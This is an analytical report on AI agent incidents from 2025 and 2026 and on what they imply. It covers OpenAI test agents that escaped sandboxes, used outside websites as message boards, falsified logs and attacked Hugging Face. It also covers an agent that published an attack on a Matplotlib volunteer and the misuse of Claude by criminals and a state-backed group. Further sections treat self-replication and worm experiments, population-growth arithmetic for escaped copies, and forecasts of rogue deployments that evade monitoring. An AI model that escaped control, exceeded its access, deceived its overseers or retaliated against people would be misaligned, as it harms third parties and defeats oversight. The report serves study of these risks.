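Li examined six of the viral episodes. None began with a clearly autonomous account. Three began with accounts whose posting rhythm pointed to human involvement, one with an account whose rhythm was mixed, and two with accounts that had posted too little to classify. Four accounts, apparently under common control, produced about a third of all the comments.

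The method can make mistakes in both directions. An autonomous agent looks irregular if its computer crashes overnight, and an owner can write an agent's opinions into its standing instructions without changing its rhythm. But Li's result agrees with the ownership figures, which come from entirely different data.

The clearest harm at Moltbook came from its open database, which exposed email addresses, private messages and the keys that controlled the agents' accounts. Anyone who found it could have taken over any agent on the site. The company secured the database after Wiz reported the problem.

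Moltbook shows more about how agents might meet than about what they would do together. OpenAI's agents had to find a neglected wiki with an unusual quirk, whereas thousands of people connected their own agents to Moltbook within days and let them read instructions from strangers.

### An agent that turned on a volunteer

In February 2026, a privately run agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a small improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used free program for drawing charts. The agent's owner had set it up to find and fix problems in scientific software. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, rejected the change because the project wanted a human to be responsible for each contribution.

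The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. Its job was to repair software, which required none of this. No other agent seems to have been involved. The harm was to Shambaugh's reputation and was probably small, since many programmers took his side and the agent posted an apology.

Most of what is known comes from Shambaugh's own account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and denied telling it to attack Shambaugh. Nobody outside can confirm the denial, and an owner who had asked for the post would have had good reason to blame the agent.

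oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* summarises a much larger search for misbehaviour that ordinary users had noticed. The researchers went through more than 180,000 transcripts that people had shared on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026, and judged 698 to be credible cases of scheming or something close to it. The rate rose about fivefold in six months, faster than general discussion of AI misbehaviour, so the rise is probably not just a matter of people talking about the subject more. It also coincided with a wave of new models and agent programs, and more people using agents for longer tasks would produce more cases even if the agents' behaviour had not changed.

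### Attacks that people direct

An agent can do a great deal of damage without leaving its task if its user is a criminal. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and extort them. The agent helped decide which data to take and how much money to demand. Its actions broke Anthropic's rules and the law, but they were what its user wanted. Anthropic discovered the operation and banned the accounts.

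A second case was a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group built a system that split each break-in into small jobs and gave them to separate instances of Claude. It used the system against about 30 organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

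Those agents divided up their work, as the agents on OpenAI's board did in July, but the spies running the attack had brought them together and given them a reason to cooperate. The spies also lied to Claude, telling it that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. About eight months later, models in Anthropic's own tests also attacked real companies because of a false belief about their situation, though Anthropic had given them that belief by accident.

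The criminal cases and the tests differ in why the people responsible did not stop the agents. In the criminal cases, a person could have called off the attack but did not want to, while the developers in the tests would have wanted to stop the agents at once but did not know that anything was happening.

### How many incidents is one incident?

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Bonta's press release says "at least 80", according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

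Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, says that OpenAI never disclosed the incidents. That can't be true of all 81, because Mills includes the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed in July. It is hard to tell how many of the others were already public without a list. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knows of, and of answering subpoenas largely with public material and redacted letters. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

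OpenAI reported that by 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Four were Australian government bodies, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. The activity ranged from getting past access controls to what OpenAI calls "agent spam", which *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) describes as posts on other people's sites that may need cleaning up.

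The two figures don't conflict. One loss of control can affect several organisations, as the July attack did, and several losses of control can affect the same organisation. An unwanted post on a wiki might warrant a letter to the wiki's owner without counting as a loss of control. The attack on Hugging Face could be counted as one attack, about 700 agents or about 17,600 recorded actions.

Anthropic's breaches can also be counted in different ways: as six runs, as three incidents, or as a single entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). If Irregular is right that every disclosure traces back to one underlying issue, they should share an entry with Google's.

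In the California case, the penalty could depend heavily on what the court counts as one violation. State law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and Bonta has named two OpenAI entities. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both, the maximum penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. If it treated each recorded action against Hugging Face as a violation, the maximum for that attack alone would be $88 million. These figures are not predictions, and the complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, which a court would count differently.

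### Missing cases and missing denominators

The public record contains only what somebody looked for, found and decided to publish. Anthropic found its three incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Google confirmed its own after a newspaper had reported them. OpenAI is still working through about 50 petabytes of data, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026), so its totals will probably rise even without new incidents. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or report.

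This makes comparisons between companies unreliable. A developer that searches thoroughly for incidents and publishes everything it finds will look worse than one that does neither. The long list of OpenAI incidents reflects real failures, but it also reflects an unusually large review, a group of volunteers searching the web specifically for OpenAI's agents, and a state investigation.

Tests run without a product's usual safeguards also exaggerate what an ordinary customer would see. Anthropic turned off the filters and monitoring it applies to its products to measure what its models could do, and it says those safeguards would have blocked what happened. The UK institute's tests had no such filters either. But the testing conditions don't fully explain the agents' behavior. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that some of the institute's agents exceeded their instructions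 even when they could have completed the task as intended.

The largest gap in the evidence is the number of runs in which nothing happened. Forty-four incidents would be far more alarming in a thousand runs than in a hundred million, and METR has no total. The 698 cases from X are out of 180,000, but that share (about 0.4%) is not the rate at which agents scheme, because people tend to share the conversations that surprise them.

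Anthropic is the exception, but its figure needs careful reading. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That total covers runs in which a model *could* have obtained internet access, and the faulty exercises were probably a small part of it. If, for example, only 600 runs had both an open connection and a target that the agent could not reach inside the exercise, the rate among those runs would be one in a hundred. Anthropic could calculate the real rate from its own records, and it would be a better guide to what agents do when they get stuck and find a way out.

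## Whether agents could copy themselves and stay running online

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's systems, so OpenAI could stop them by ending their runs. According to its technical report, OpenAI had shut down the workloads using the internal research model and closely related models by 23 July, and it stopped all training and use of that model on 25 July. Staff then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July, which shows that a company can take days to find everything it is running, even when it is looking.

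The agents left behind 22 administrator accounts they had created, which OpenAI removed. They had also installed a small program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. But the program contained no language model, so once the agents stopped, nothing was writing commands for it.

No published account of the summer's incidents describes an agent copying its model's weights to an outside machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier sandbox escape by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, did not involve weights either. In October, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still classed full escape as hypothetical. This does not prove that no weights were copied out, because by 19 July agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI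 has since begun tightening access to its weights.

### What an escaped copy would need

An agent can easily copy the small parts of itself, such as its instructions, its notes and the program that runs its loop. But if the copy still sends its text to a model on the developer's computers, the developer can cut it off. To run where the developer can't do that, a copy would need:

- the model's weights;
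- hardware with enough memory to run them;
- money to rent the hardware, or access to somebody else's;
- a working installation, so that the copied model actually answers;
- a way to avoid removal.

Researchers had tested several of these before 2026. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that agents running on two open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) had started working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. A follow-up by the same team reached 70% with a smaller model. The agents already had access to the machine that would run the copy, so these trials mainly tested installation.

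METR's 2024 analysis of "rogue replication" considered agents that acquire their own resources and evade shutdown. It found no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying, but it was based on argument about what future agents might do and included no tests of existing ones.

The RepliBench tests of 2025 covered more steps, including obtaining resources, getting model weights out, installing them and keeping the copy running. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. An agent could reach that level while failing most of its tries, because a 7% chance of success on each gives about a 52% chance over ten if the tries are independent (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). RepliBench also scored the tasks separately, so an agent never had to complete them in sequence.

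Air and colleagues report that AISI's measure of self-replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Over roughly the same period, the leading companies gave the ability less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy once listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer does. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

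### Breaking in, copying and starting again

Air and colleagues, at the nonprofit Palisade Research, published the first test of the whole sequence in May 2026. An agent had to break into a server, copy a model and its harness onto it, and get the copied model to answer a request. The researchers gave the agent the server's address and a prompt telling it what to do, and it then worked without human help.

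Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves in this test because they run on their developers' computers and have no access to their own weights. Instead, they copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Qwen models copied their own weights.

| Model doing the copying | Refused | Working copies among the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
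| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 of 50 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 42 of 127 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Claude Opus 4.6 was no better than Opus 4.5 at breaking into the target, and almost all of its improvement came from being much better at getting the copied model to work afterwards. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 runs that it did not refuse and copied the weights in 32 of them, but only six of the copies ever responded.

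Counting refusals as failures would cut GPT-5.4's rate from 33% to 15%. The Qwen models' refusals were inconsistent, though, and presenting the task as a security exercise could get around them. Refusals are also weak evidence about an agent that decides to copy itself, since nobody would be asking it to.

The researchers then had copies make further copies. In one run, an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India. At each step, the agent found a different weakness in the next machine and installed a copy of itself there. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers ended it after the third copy.

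This was one successful chain, and most attempts at each step failed. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of first steps, 9% of second steps and 6% of third steps. With one try at each step, it would complete a full chain about once in a thousand attempts (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001). With ten independent tries at each step, the chance would be about 25%. A copy that can keep trying is far more dangerous than its success rate on a single try suggests, if nobody notices the failures.

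The targets were easy because each had a single planted weakness, no defences, and a stored login that a real website would rarely expose. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model, but they did not test this step. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI models are approaching the ability to replicate autonomously*, also considers fully independent replication unproven.

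### Weights, hardware and money

An agent running on an open-weight model doesn't need to steal the weights to copy itself. In some runs, the agent worked out that the same model was on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there instead of copying the file from its own machine. The researchers hadn't suggested this.

The weights of a commercial model are much harder to obtain because the developer guards them. They are also large. The file for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B is about 119 gigabytes, which takes about 16 minutes to send over a one-gigabit connection and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. A transfer of this size leaves traces, though companies that work with AI move such files routinely.

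The model then has to fit in the memory of a machine's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. A "122B" model has 122 billion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. At about one byte per parameter, it needs two GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Renting both costs $5–8 an hour, or roughly $3,700–5,800 a month. Qwen3.6-27B fits on one older GPU, which rents for about $700–1,500 a month.

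The largest open-weight models need more GPUs. Kimi K2, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill 13 such GPUs. Compressing them to half a byte each cuts that to seven, which fits in a single eight-GPU server but leaves little memory for the model's work. An escaped model of this size would need expensive equipment but not a data centre.

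There is less evidence on whether agents could pay for what they need. Air and colleagues supplied the machines, so their agents never had to pay for one. The agent that tried to buy a phone number in Anthropic's tests never managed to pay for it. Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, suggested to Ortutay that an agent could get money such as Bitcoin, or run on an account whose owner is paying without knowing the agent is there. Using someone else's account would avoid the payment problem only until the owner checked the bill.

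### Worms, from 1988 to the language model

Programs that spread by copying themselves are much older than AI agents. Anthropic has warned that self-replicating AI may arrive soon, but Bonifacic (2026) writes in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the threat is less novel than it seems.

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that spread between computers through a few weaknesses in common software. The usual estimate, which was partly guesswork, is that it reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. The program was supposed to leave a machine alone if it found a copy already running there. But one time in seven it stayed anyway, and the accumulating copies slowed machines to a halt.

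The Morris worm had no goals and could not adapt. Programmers worked out how it spread and circulated fixes within days. Later worms did far more damage but could not adapt either. WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 and disrupted British hospitals, although a patch for the weakness it used had been available for months.

A language model could remove that limitation by working out a new attack for each machine. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that works this way and released it into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The network included servers, office computers and simulated household devices, each with at least one weakness. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that ran on a single GPU. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each time.

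On average, the worm identified weaknesses in 31.3 of the 33 machines, gained administrator access to 23.1 and started copies of itself on 20.4. Only 44% of its attempts to break in succeeded, and most failures came from faulty code it wrote, but other copies kept retrying the machines where attempts had failed. The most distant copies were seven generations removed from the original. The agents could also exploit weaknesses published after the model's training ended, because the researchers let them read public advisories. They succeeded in 41 of 67 such attempts. Patching one weakness would not have stopped this worm, although it stopped earlier ones.

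Most of the copies did not include a model. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having GPUs, and copies on the other machines sent their queries to a model elsewhere. In the main experiment, the model always ran on the researchers' shared GPUs. In a separate test, the worm tried to install a model on a captured GPU machine and succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the shared GPUs may have made the worm spread faster than it would from a single machine.

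The worm's copies also divided up targets and shared stolen passwords, much as OpenAI's agents did in July. But the researchers had written the worm's coordination system and special tools for installing copies, so the experiment shows what a person could build but is much weaker evidence of what an agent would do unprompted.

Another kind of worm copies text instead of software. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), which studies this kind, points out that many agents now keep permanent workspaces and load text from them as they run. If one agent writes a harmful instruction into a file that others read, they may follow it and write it into more files.

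Such a worm needs no weights, hardware or money of its own, because people are already paying to run the agents it infects. It could spread well on a site like Moltbook, where thousands of agents read posts from strangers. But if the agents depend on a company's model, the company can filter the worm's instruction or stop serving the agents that carry it, which it could not do after a full escape.

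### When copies outnumber removals

Suppose that each copy starts b new copies a day on average, and that each faces removal at a rate of d a day. If there are N₀ copies at the start, the expected number after t days is

N(t) = N₀ × e^((b − d)t)

If b = 0.2 and d = 0.1 per day, a copy on average starts a new one every five days and lasts ten days. The population then grows at a net rate of 0.1 per day and doubles about every seven days (ln 2 ÷ 0.1). A hundred copies would become about 2,000 in a month.

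If defenders remove copies faster, at d = 0.3, a copy lasts a little over three days. The net rate is then −0.1, and the population halves about every seven days. After a month, it would have fallen from a hundred copies to about five.

The ratio b/d is the average number of new copies each copy starts before it is removed. It is 2 in the first case and about 0.67 in the second. Defenders have to keep this ratio below one, but they do not have to find every copy at once.

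Chance matters a lot when there are few copies. Even with b = 0.2 and d = 0.1, a single copy and its descendants have a 50% chance (d/b) of dying out, because somebody may remove the copy before it spreads. With ten independent copies, the chance that all ten lines die out is only about 0.1% (0.5¹⁰). Defenders therefore have a much better chance of stopping an escape if they catch it early than if they catch it a week later.

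Nobody has measured b or d for an AI agent on the real internet, but the experiments give some idea of what b would be. It is roughly the number of suitable machines a copy finds each day times its chance of installing itself on each one. Copying took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's tests, so speed would not be the main limit.

Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder. If companies removed each copy as soon as they detected it, and the detection rate was constant, d would be ln 2 ÷ 10, or about 0.07 per day. At a 33% success rate, a copy would then have to find a suitable machine about every five days for the population to grow. At 6%, it would have to find more than one a day, which looks very difficult for a model that must run on every machine it captures, since few servers on the open internet have the right GPUs.

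Neither rate would stay constant. Copies would take over the easiest targets first, which would lower b. In Guan and colleagues' network, the number of copies rose in roughly a straight line at first and then slowed, instead of growing exponentially. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, or about three machines a day. The network was small, so the result doesn't show what would happen on a larger one, but it is a reason not to project the formula far ahead.

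Removal would probably become faster as defenders learned what to look for. A model that keeps a GPU busy is more conspicuous than an ordinary intruder, and GPU owners have a good reason to watch their equipment. But when a copy runs on honestly rented hardware, there is no victim to notice it. Guan and colleagues also designed their worm so that surviving copies could recapture cleaned machines, and they left out features that would have helped it hide. Nobody was defending their network or Palisade's, so neither experiment measured d.

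Copying weights also would not make later generations better at surviving. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) notes that perfect copies have no differences for evolution to select from. An agent could still change the program around its model, and Guan and colleagues saw agents do this several times after a failed attack. Later copies could inherit such changes even if the weights stayed the same.

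### Amodei's forecast of an internet-wide swarm

In the central sentence of his September essay, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*, Amodei wrote that within six to 12 months "such a swarm could be capable" of seizing "the entire internet" with a "persistent botnet". Franzen explains that "such a swarm" means a more capable version of the one that attacked Hugging Face.

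The forecast describes what a swarm could do and does not predict that one will try. The period it covers, counted from 12 September 2026, runs from March to September 2027, so it has not yet begun. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the earlier date, "as soon as six months from now", which can make the forecast sound more definite than it is.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that such a takeover is unlikely anytime soon. He said the fear would be more realistic if there were theoretical evidence that a model could copy itself onto other systems. But the smartest current models need "massive data centers just to run them", he said, and little of the world's computing equipment could host them.

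The May and June experiments had already produced evidence that models could replicate in practice, though only smaller ones. Thickstun makes a better point about hardware, but it applies to the most capable models, and Thickstun overstates how much hardware one copy needs. Companies need data centres to train models and serve millions of users, but a single copy can run on far less, and one installation can answer requests from many agents.

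A botnet needs even less hardware per machine. Most of the hijacked devices could be cameras or routers that run no model themselves but can reach a few machines that do. Guan and colleagues built their worm this way. The hardware objection therefore rules out running a frontier model on every device, but Amodei's forecast does not require that. The objection still bears on whether the botnet would be "persistent", because defenders who found the few machines running the model could leave the other devices without instructions.

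The claim that agents could take over the entire internet is harder to support. The experimental worm copied itself to 62% of the machines in a week, on a network where every machine was vulnerable and nobody was fighting back. The internet also contains well-defended systems that differ greatly from one another. A much better model would do better than the 2025 one in the experiment, but nobody has shown one taking over a defended network of any size. The evidence makes it far more plausible that a swarm could capture a few per cent of the world's devices, which could still do enormous harm.

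Other sceptics focus on how the July agents escaped. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who works at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne and sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told Ortutay that the attack was an example of negligence. Misra called the sandboxes' security "extremely lax". If they are right, better sandboxes would make a repeat less likely, but would not contain models that anyone can download. OpenAI expects open-source models to be comparably capable soon. A criminal could then start a swarm without getting past any developer's sandbox.

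Defenders will have better AI too, and Ortutay notes that both sides in cybersecurity have always kept improving. A company like Google could strengthen its systems quickly, while schools, hospitals and water plants may take years. A worm needs only enough weak machines to spread faster than its copies are removed (b above d), so this difference in speed matters more than the average quality of defences.

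### Cotra's forecast of a rogue deployment

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the July attack, made a different forecast at the end of August, speaking for herself and not for METR. She thinks that by about the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents will probably be able to establish a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running covertly inside an AI company.

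Cotra was forecasting an ability, though some readers took this as a prediction of an AI takeover in six months. She described takeover as a plausible later result. In her account, the agents would weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the hidden group could gain control over how the company developed future models. Governments and armed forces might by then depend on those models, which could give the group access to physical force.

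This route avoids most of the obstacles to escaping onto the internet. The weights are already installed on suitable hardware, and the company pays for the electricity. The agents would need to avoid removal, which means keeping d in the growth formula close to zero, but they would not need to copy themselves to another company's machines.

Some evidence suggests that before the summer, agents were partway to being able to copy themselves and stay running online. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main finding of its *Frontier Risk Report*, that the agents four AI companies were using internally "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. "Plausibly" and "minimal" are important qualifications, and starting a deployment is easier than keeping it going.

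The July agents were poor at hiding. Their activity brought down a package store, and Wijk and colleagues found that they were trying to deceive an automated scorer, with little thought for human investigators. Cotra acknowledges this but thinks they could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool people. Their skill at altering records makes that a reasonable inference, though nobody has tested it. Hiding for months from a company that is actively searching is much harder than fooling a scorer once.

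The simplest answer to Cotra is that a company can switch off its own machines, as OpenAI did in July. It could also run dangerous tests on computers with no outside connections. Both would work against a deployment the company knew about, but Cotra's scenario depends on the company not knowing, and on its relying so heavily on AI agents that stopping them all would be very costly. That reliance may take more than six months to develop, which is consistent with her forecast but leaves more time to prevent the later stages.

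Both forecasts also depend on a swarm that tries to keep running, or a person who wants to keep it running. In controlled tests, models have tried to copy themselves under particular pressures. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus took its own weights in 35–80% of trials after training on documents that said its developer would retrain it to obey harmful requests. Without those documents, the rate was 0.5%. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to 2025, even as models became more capable of replicating themselves.

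The July agents were trying to get a score, and a copy running in another country would not have helped. Copying could become useful if developers train agents on goals that take months, because an agent is more likely to reach such a goal if it is still running. A criminal's worm does not need that training to spread, because spreading is part of its instructions.

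## How the agents were noticed and stopped

Agents that share what they find gain a lot from a few extra days, even if they can't copy themselves, because each discovery gives the others a new starting point. On 11 and 12 July, OpenAI's agents went from running commands in one place on Hugging Face's servers to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. This took less than 13 hours, according to OpenAI's technical report. A security team that reviewed its alerts once a day could have missed all of it.

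Even after people notice the agents, somebody has to understand what they are seeing and be able to stop the runs. In both of the main cases, people saw signs of the agents weeks before anyone stopped them.

### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

Most of this chronology relies on OpenAI's own account, because its agreement with Wijk and colleagues did not cover how well its safeguards or investigation had worked.

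In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board in the package store and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. OpenAI has not explained what the team did next.

On 27 June, the day after agents gained administrator access to the store, a security tool raised an alert that something was checking machines on the research network for open connections. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and worked out that its agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

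This was probably the best chance to stop the agents that OpenAI missed. The alarm worked, and the people who responded knew much of what had caused it. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test were inside Hugging Face's systems. Suspicious network activity may have looked fairly normal during a hacking test, although OpenAI does not give this as the reason it missed the chance.

The store stopped working on 4 July, which forced a response. Responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that somebody had taken over the store. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weakness that had given agents administrator rights, and had a rebuilt store running early on 6 July. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the board or its significance, although responders on 27 June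 had identified a message board.

OpenAI repaired the store and restarted the tests on 7 July. The first of the restarted runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 that day. By 00:06 agents were back on the internet, and by the next afternoon they had a new board. The internal research model had trained while the old board was in use, so it may have kept the habit of looking for a board even after the messages were wiped.

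Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. On 17 July, OpenAI still did not know that the intrusion came from its own test, and it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that finally led to a shutdown came at 12:03 on 19 July. Agents had gone back to attacking OpenAI's own systems, and the alert flagged unusual use of credentials linked to the package store. Without this second attack, OpenAI might have learned of the first only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the address of OpenAI's store.

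OpenAI began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool, and took full control of one of the machines running the store. They also created another administrator account.

### Three weeks on the wiki

The German wiki's volunteer moderator noticed the agents' posts on 2 June, nine days after their first successful edit, and began deleting them. This hardly slowed the agents, which made most of their edits in the week from 16 June.

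The moderator could delete pages, but only the company running the agents could stop them from writing more. About half the agents chose names that suggested a connection with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can use such a name on an open wiki.

The edits stopped on 22 June. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that they stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses tied to OpenAI. The researchers who found the posts infer that employees had learned of the activity and shut the agents down. This inference is reasonable, but the runs might have finished on their own, and OpenAI has not said when it learned of the wiki. If the inference is right, somebody at OpenAI knew its agents were using an outside website as a message board almost three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

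Outsiders identified the agents only in late August. Von Arx and Slade Byrd told Seetharaman and Satter that they recognised the agents by their speed and their focus on the kind of technical question that AI companies use in tests. Satter and Seetharaman report that by 9 September OpenAI had still not contacted Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki. The wiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

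### What ended each episode

| Date | What stopped or interrupted the agents | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | Edits to the wiki ceased, probably because OpenAI ended the runs | A short burst of edits on another topic on 1–2 July |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI took the package store offline and rebuilt it | A new message board on 8 July |
| 12 July | Many runs ended together at about 01:30 | The remaining agents continued the attack |
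| 13 July | Hugging Face revoked credentials and cut off access | Agents turned back to OpenAI's systems |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI stopped the runs and blocked ExploitGym | OpenAI shut down the model family over the following days |

The interruption on 12 July removed the attack's main coordinators eight days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved. Two batches of agents with different start times stopped at the same moment, so it is unlikely that they had all used up their budgets. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process stopped them, in which case the biggest interruption to the attack may have been an accident. They did not examine the ends of the agents' records to confirm the cause.

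OpenAI decided on the final shutdown, which extended beyond the test. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the pause covered some aspects of training. On 26 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

### Whether the agents resisted

When Hugging Face cut them off, the agents treated it mostly as a technical fault. One found that its access token had expired, considered making a new one, saw that it lacked the access, and decided to wait. Another blamed an error message on heavy traffic and also waited. A third posted on the board that a token no longer worked and that its line of work could not continue.

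The agents on the wiki were more persistent, making backup pages to get around the moderator's deletions. The moderator was deleting their messages, not ending their runs, and a backup page does nothing to keep an agent running. Nolan nevertheless describes the backups as an attempt to keep going after being caught.

No published account describes an agent trying to stop OpenAI from ending its run. In the July transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often thought about getting past automated security checks, but they thought about hiding from people only rarely and weakly. In one of the clearer cases, an agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code in innocent-sounding terms. Another agent considered keeping a method off the board in case its use led someone to fix the weakness.

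This is only weak evidence that such agents would accept a shutdown. The runs that stopped on 12 July seem to have ended without warning, so those agents would have had no chance to resist. The outside investigation also covered only events up to 13 July, six days before OpenAI began its own shutdown. By then agents had credentials for the company's monitoring tool, though OpenAI reports no attempt to use them to disable it.

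Some July agents agreed to end their own runs early for the sake of an experiment, which would be odd for agents determined to survive. They seem to have cared more about passing the test than about continuing to run.

### The monitoring that was not running

Before July, OpenAI had AI monitors that read models' chains of thought. They covered many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems."

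OpenAI ran this test retrospectively on its own incident and has published few details. The result applies to the monitoring system in use in late August. By then OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to improve detection of this kind of behaviour, so the monitors in use in early July may have been less effective than the result suggests. The result is also little evidence of how well the monitors would detect an unfamiliar kind of incident.

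OpenAI doesn't report a false alarm rate. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 runs, staff would have 200 false alarms to check, and they might start to dismiss real ones.

The claim is still plausible, because these agents hid very little in their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the recorded results of some commands, mostly as small tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs its monitors use, which is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding unless the monitors use different records. But the agents showed little interest in altering their chains of thought, so a monitor reading their reasoning could still have caught them.

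Newer models may be harder to catch this way. Nolan reports that OpenAI found that the reasoning of its next model, Astra, can reveal substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

"More than a day" would have been enough time to protect Hugging Face, provided that somebody acted on the alert. Agents first got internal files from Hugging Face early on 11 July, but they had already taken over another company's application on the morning of 9 July. OpenAI does not say exactly when the alert would have come, so it is unclear whether it would have been in time to protect that company.

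On 27 June, staff received an alert, investigated it and let the run continue because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

A search of the roughly 1,300 transcripts found no agent that tried to tell a human about the hacking or cheating, though three to six considered it. One of them reasoned, "We can notify? No user."

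### The dispute over disclosure

OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, one day after finding evidence of the connection. It acknowledged the wiki episode only after Reuters reported it on 4 September.

Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Four people said some OpenAI investigators wanted to look at the wider pattern but met resistance from others in the company, including legal advisers. A spokesperson responded, "Claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false."

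Willison calls this denial "quite narrow". It covers the lawyers but not the other people who allegedly resisted. The sources are anonymous, however, so outsiders cannot easily test their account. Nolan says that executives had pressured employees to keep quiet. The Reuters story describes secrecy and resistance to a wider investigation, but not this pressure on employees.

Willison also doubts that a cover-up would make sense, since the evidence was on public websites. But it was there for two months before any outsider is known to have recognised it.

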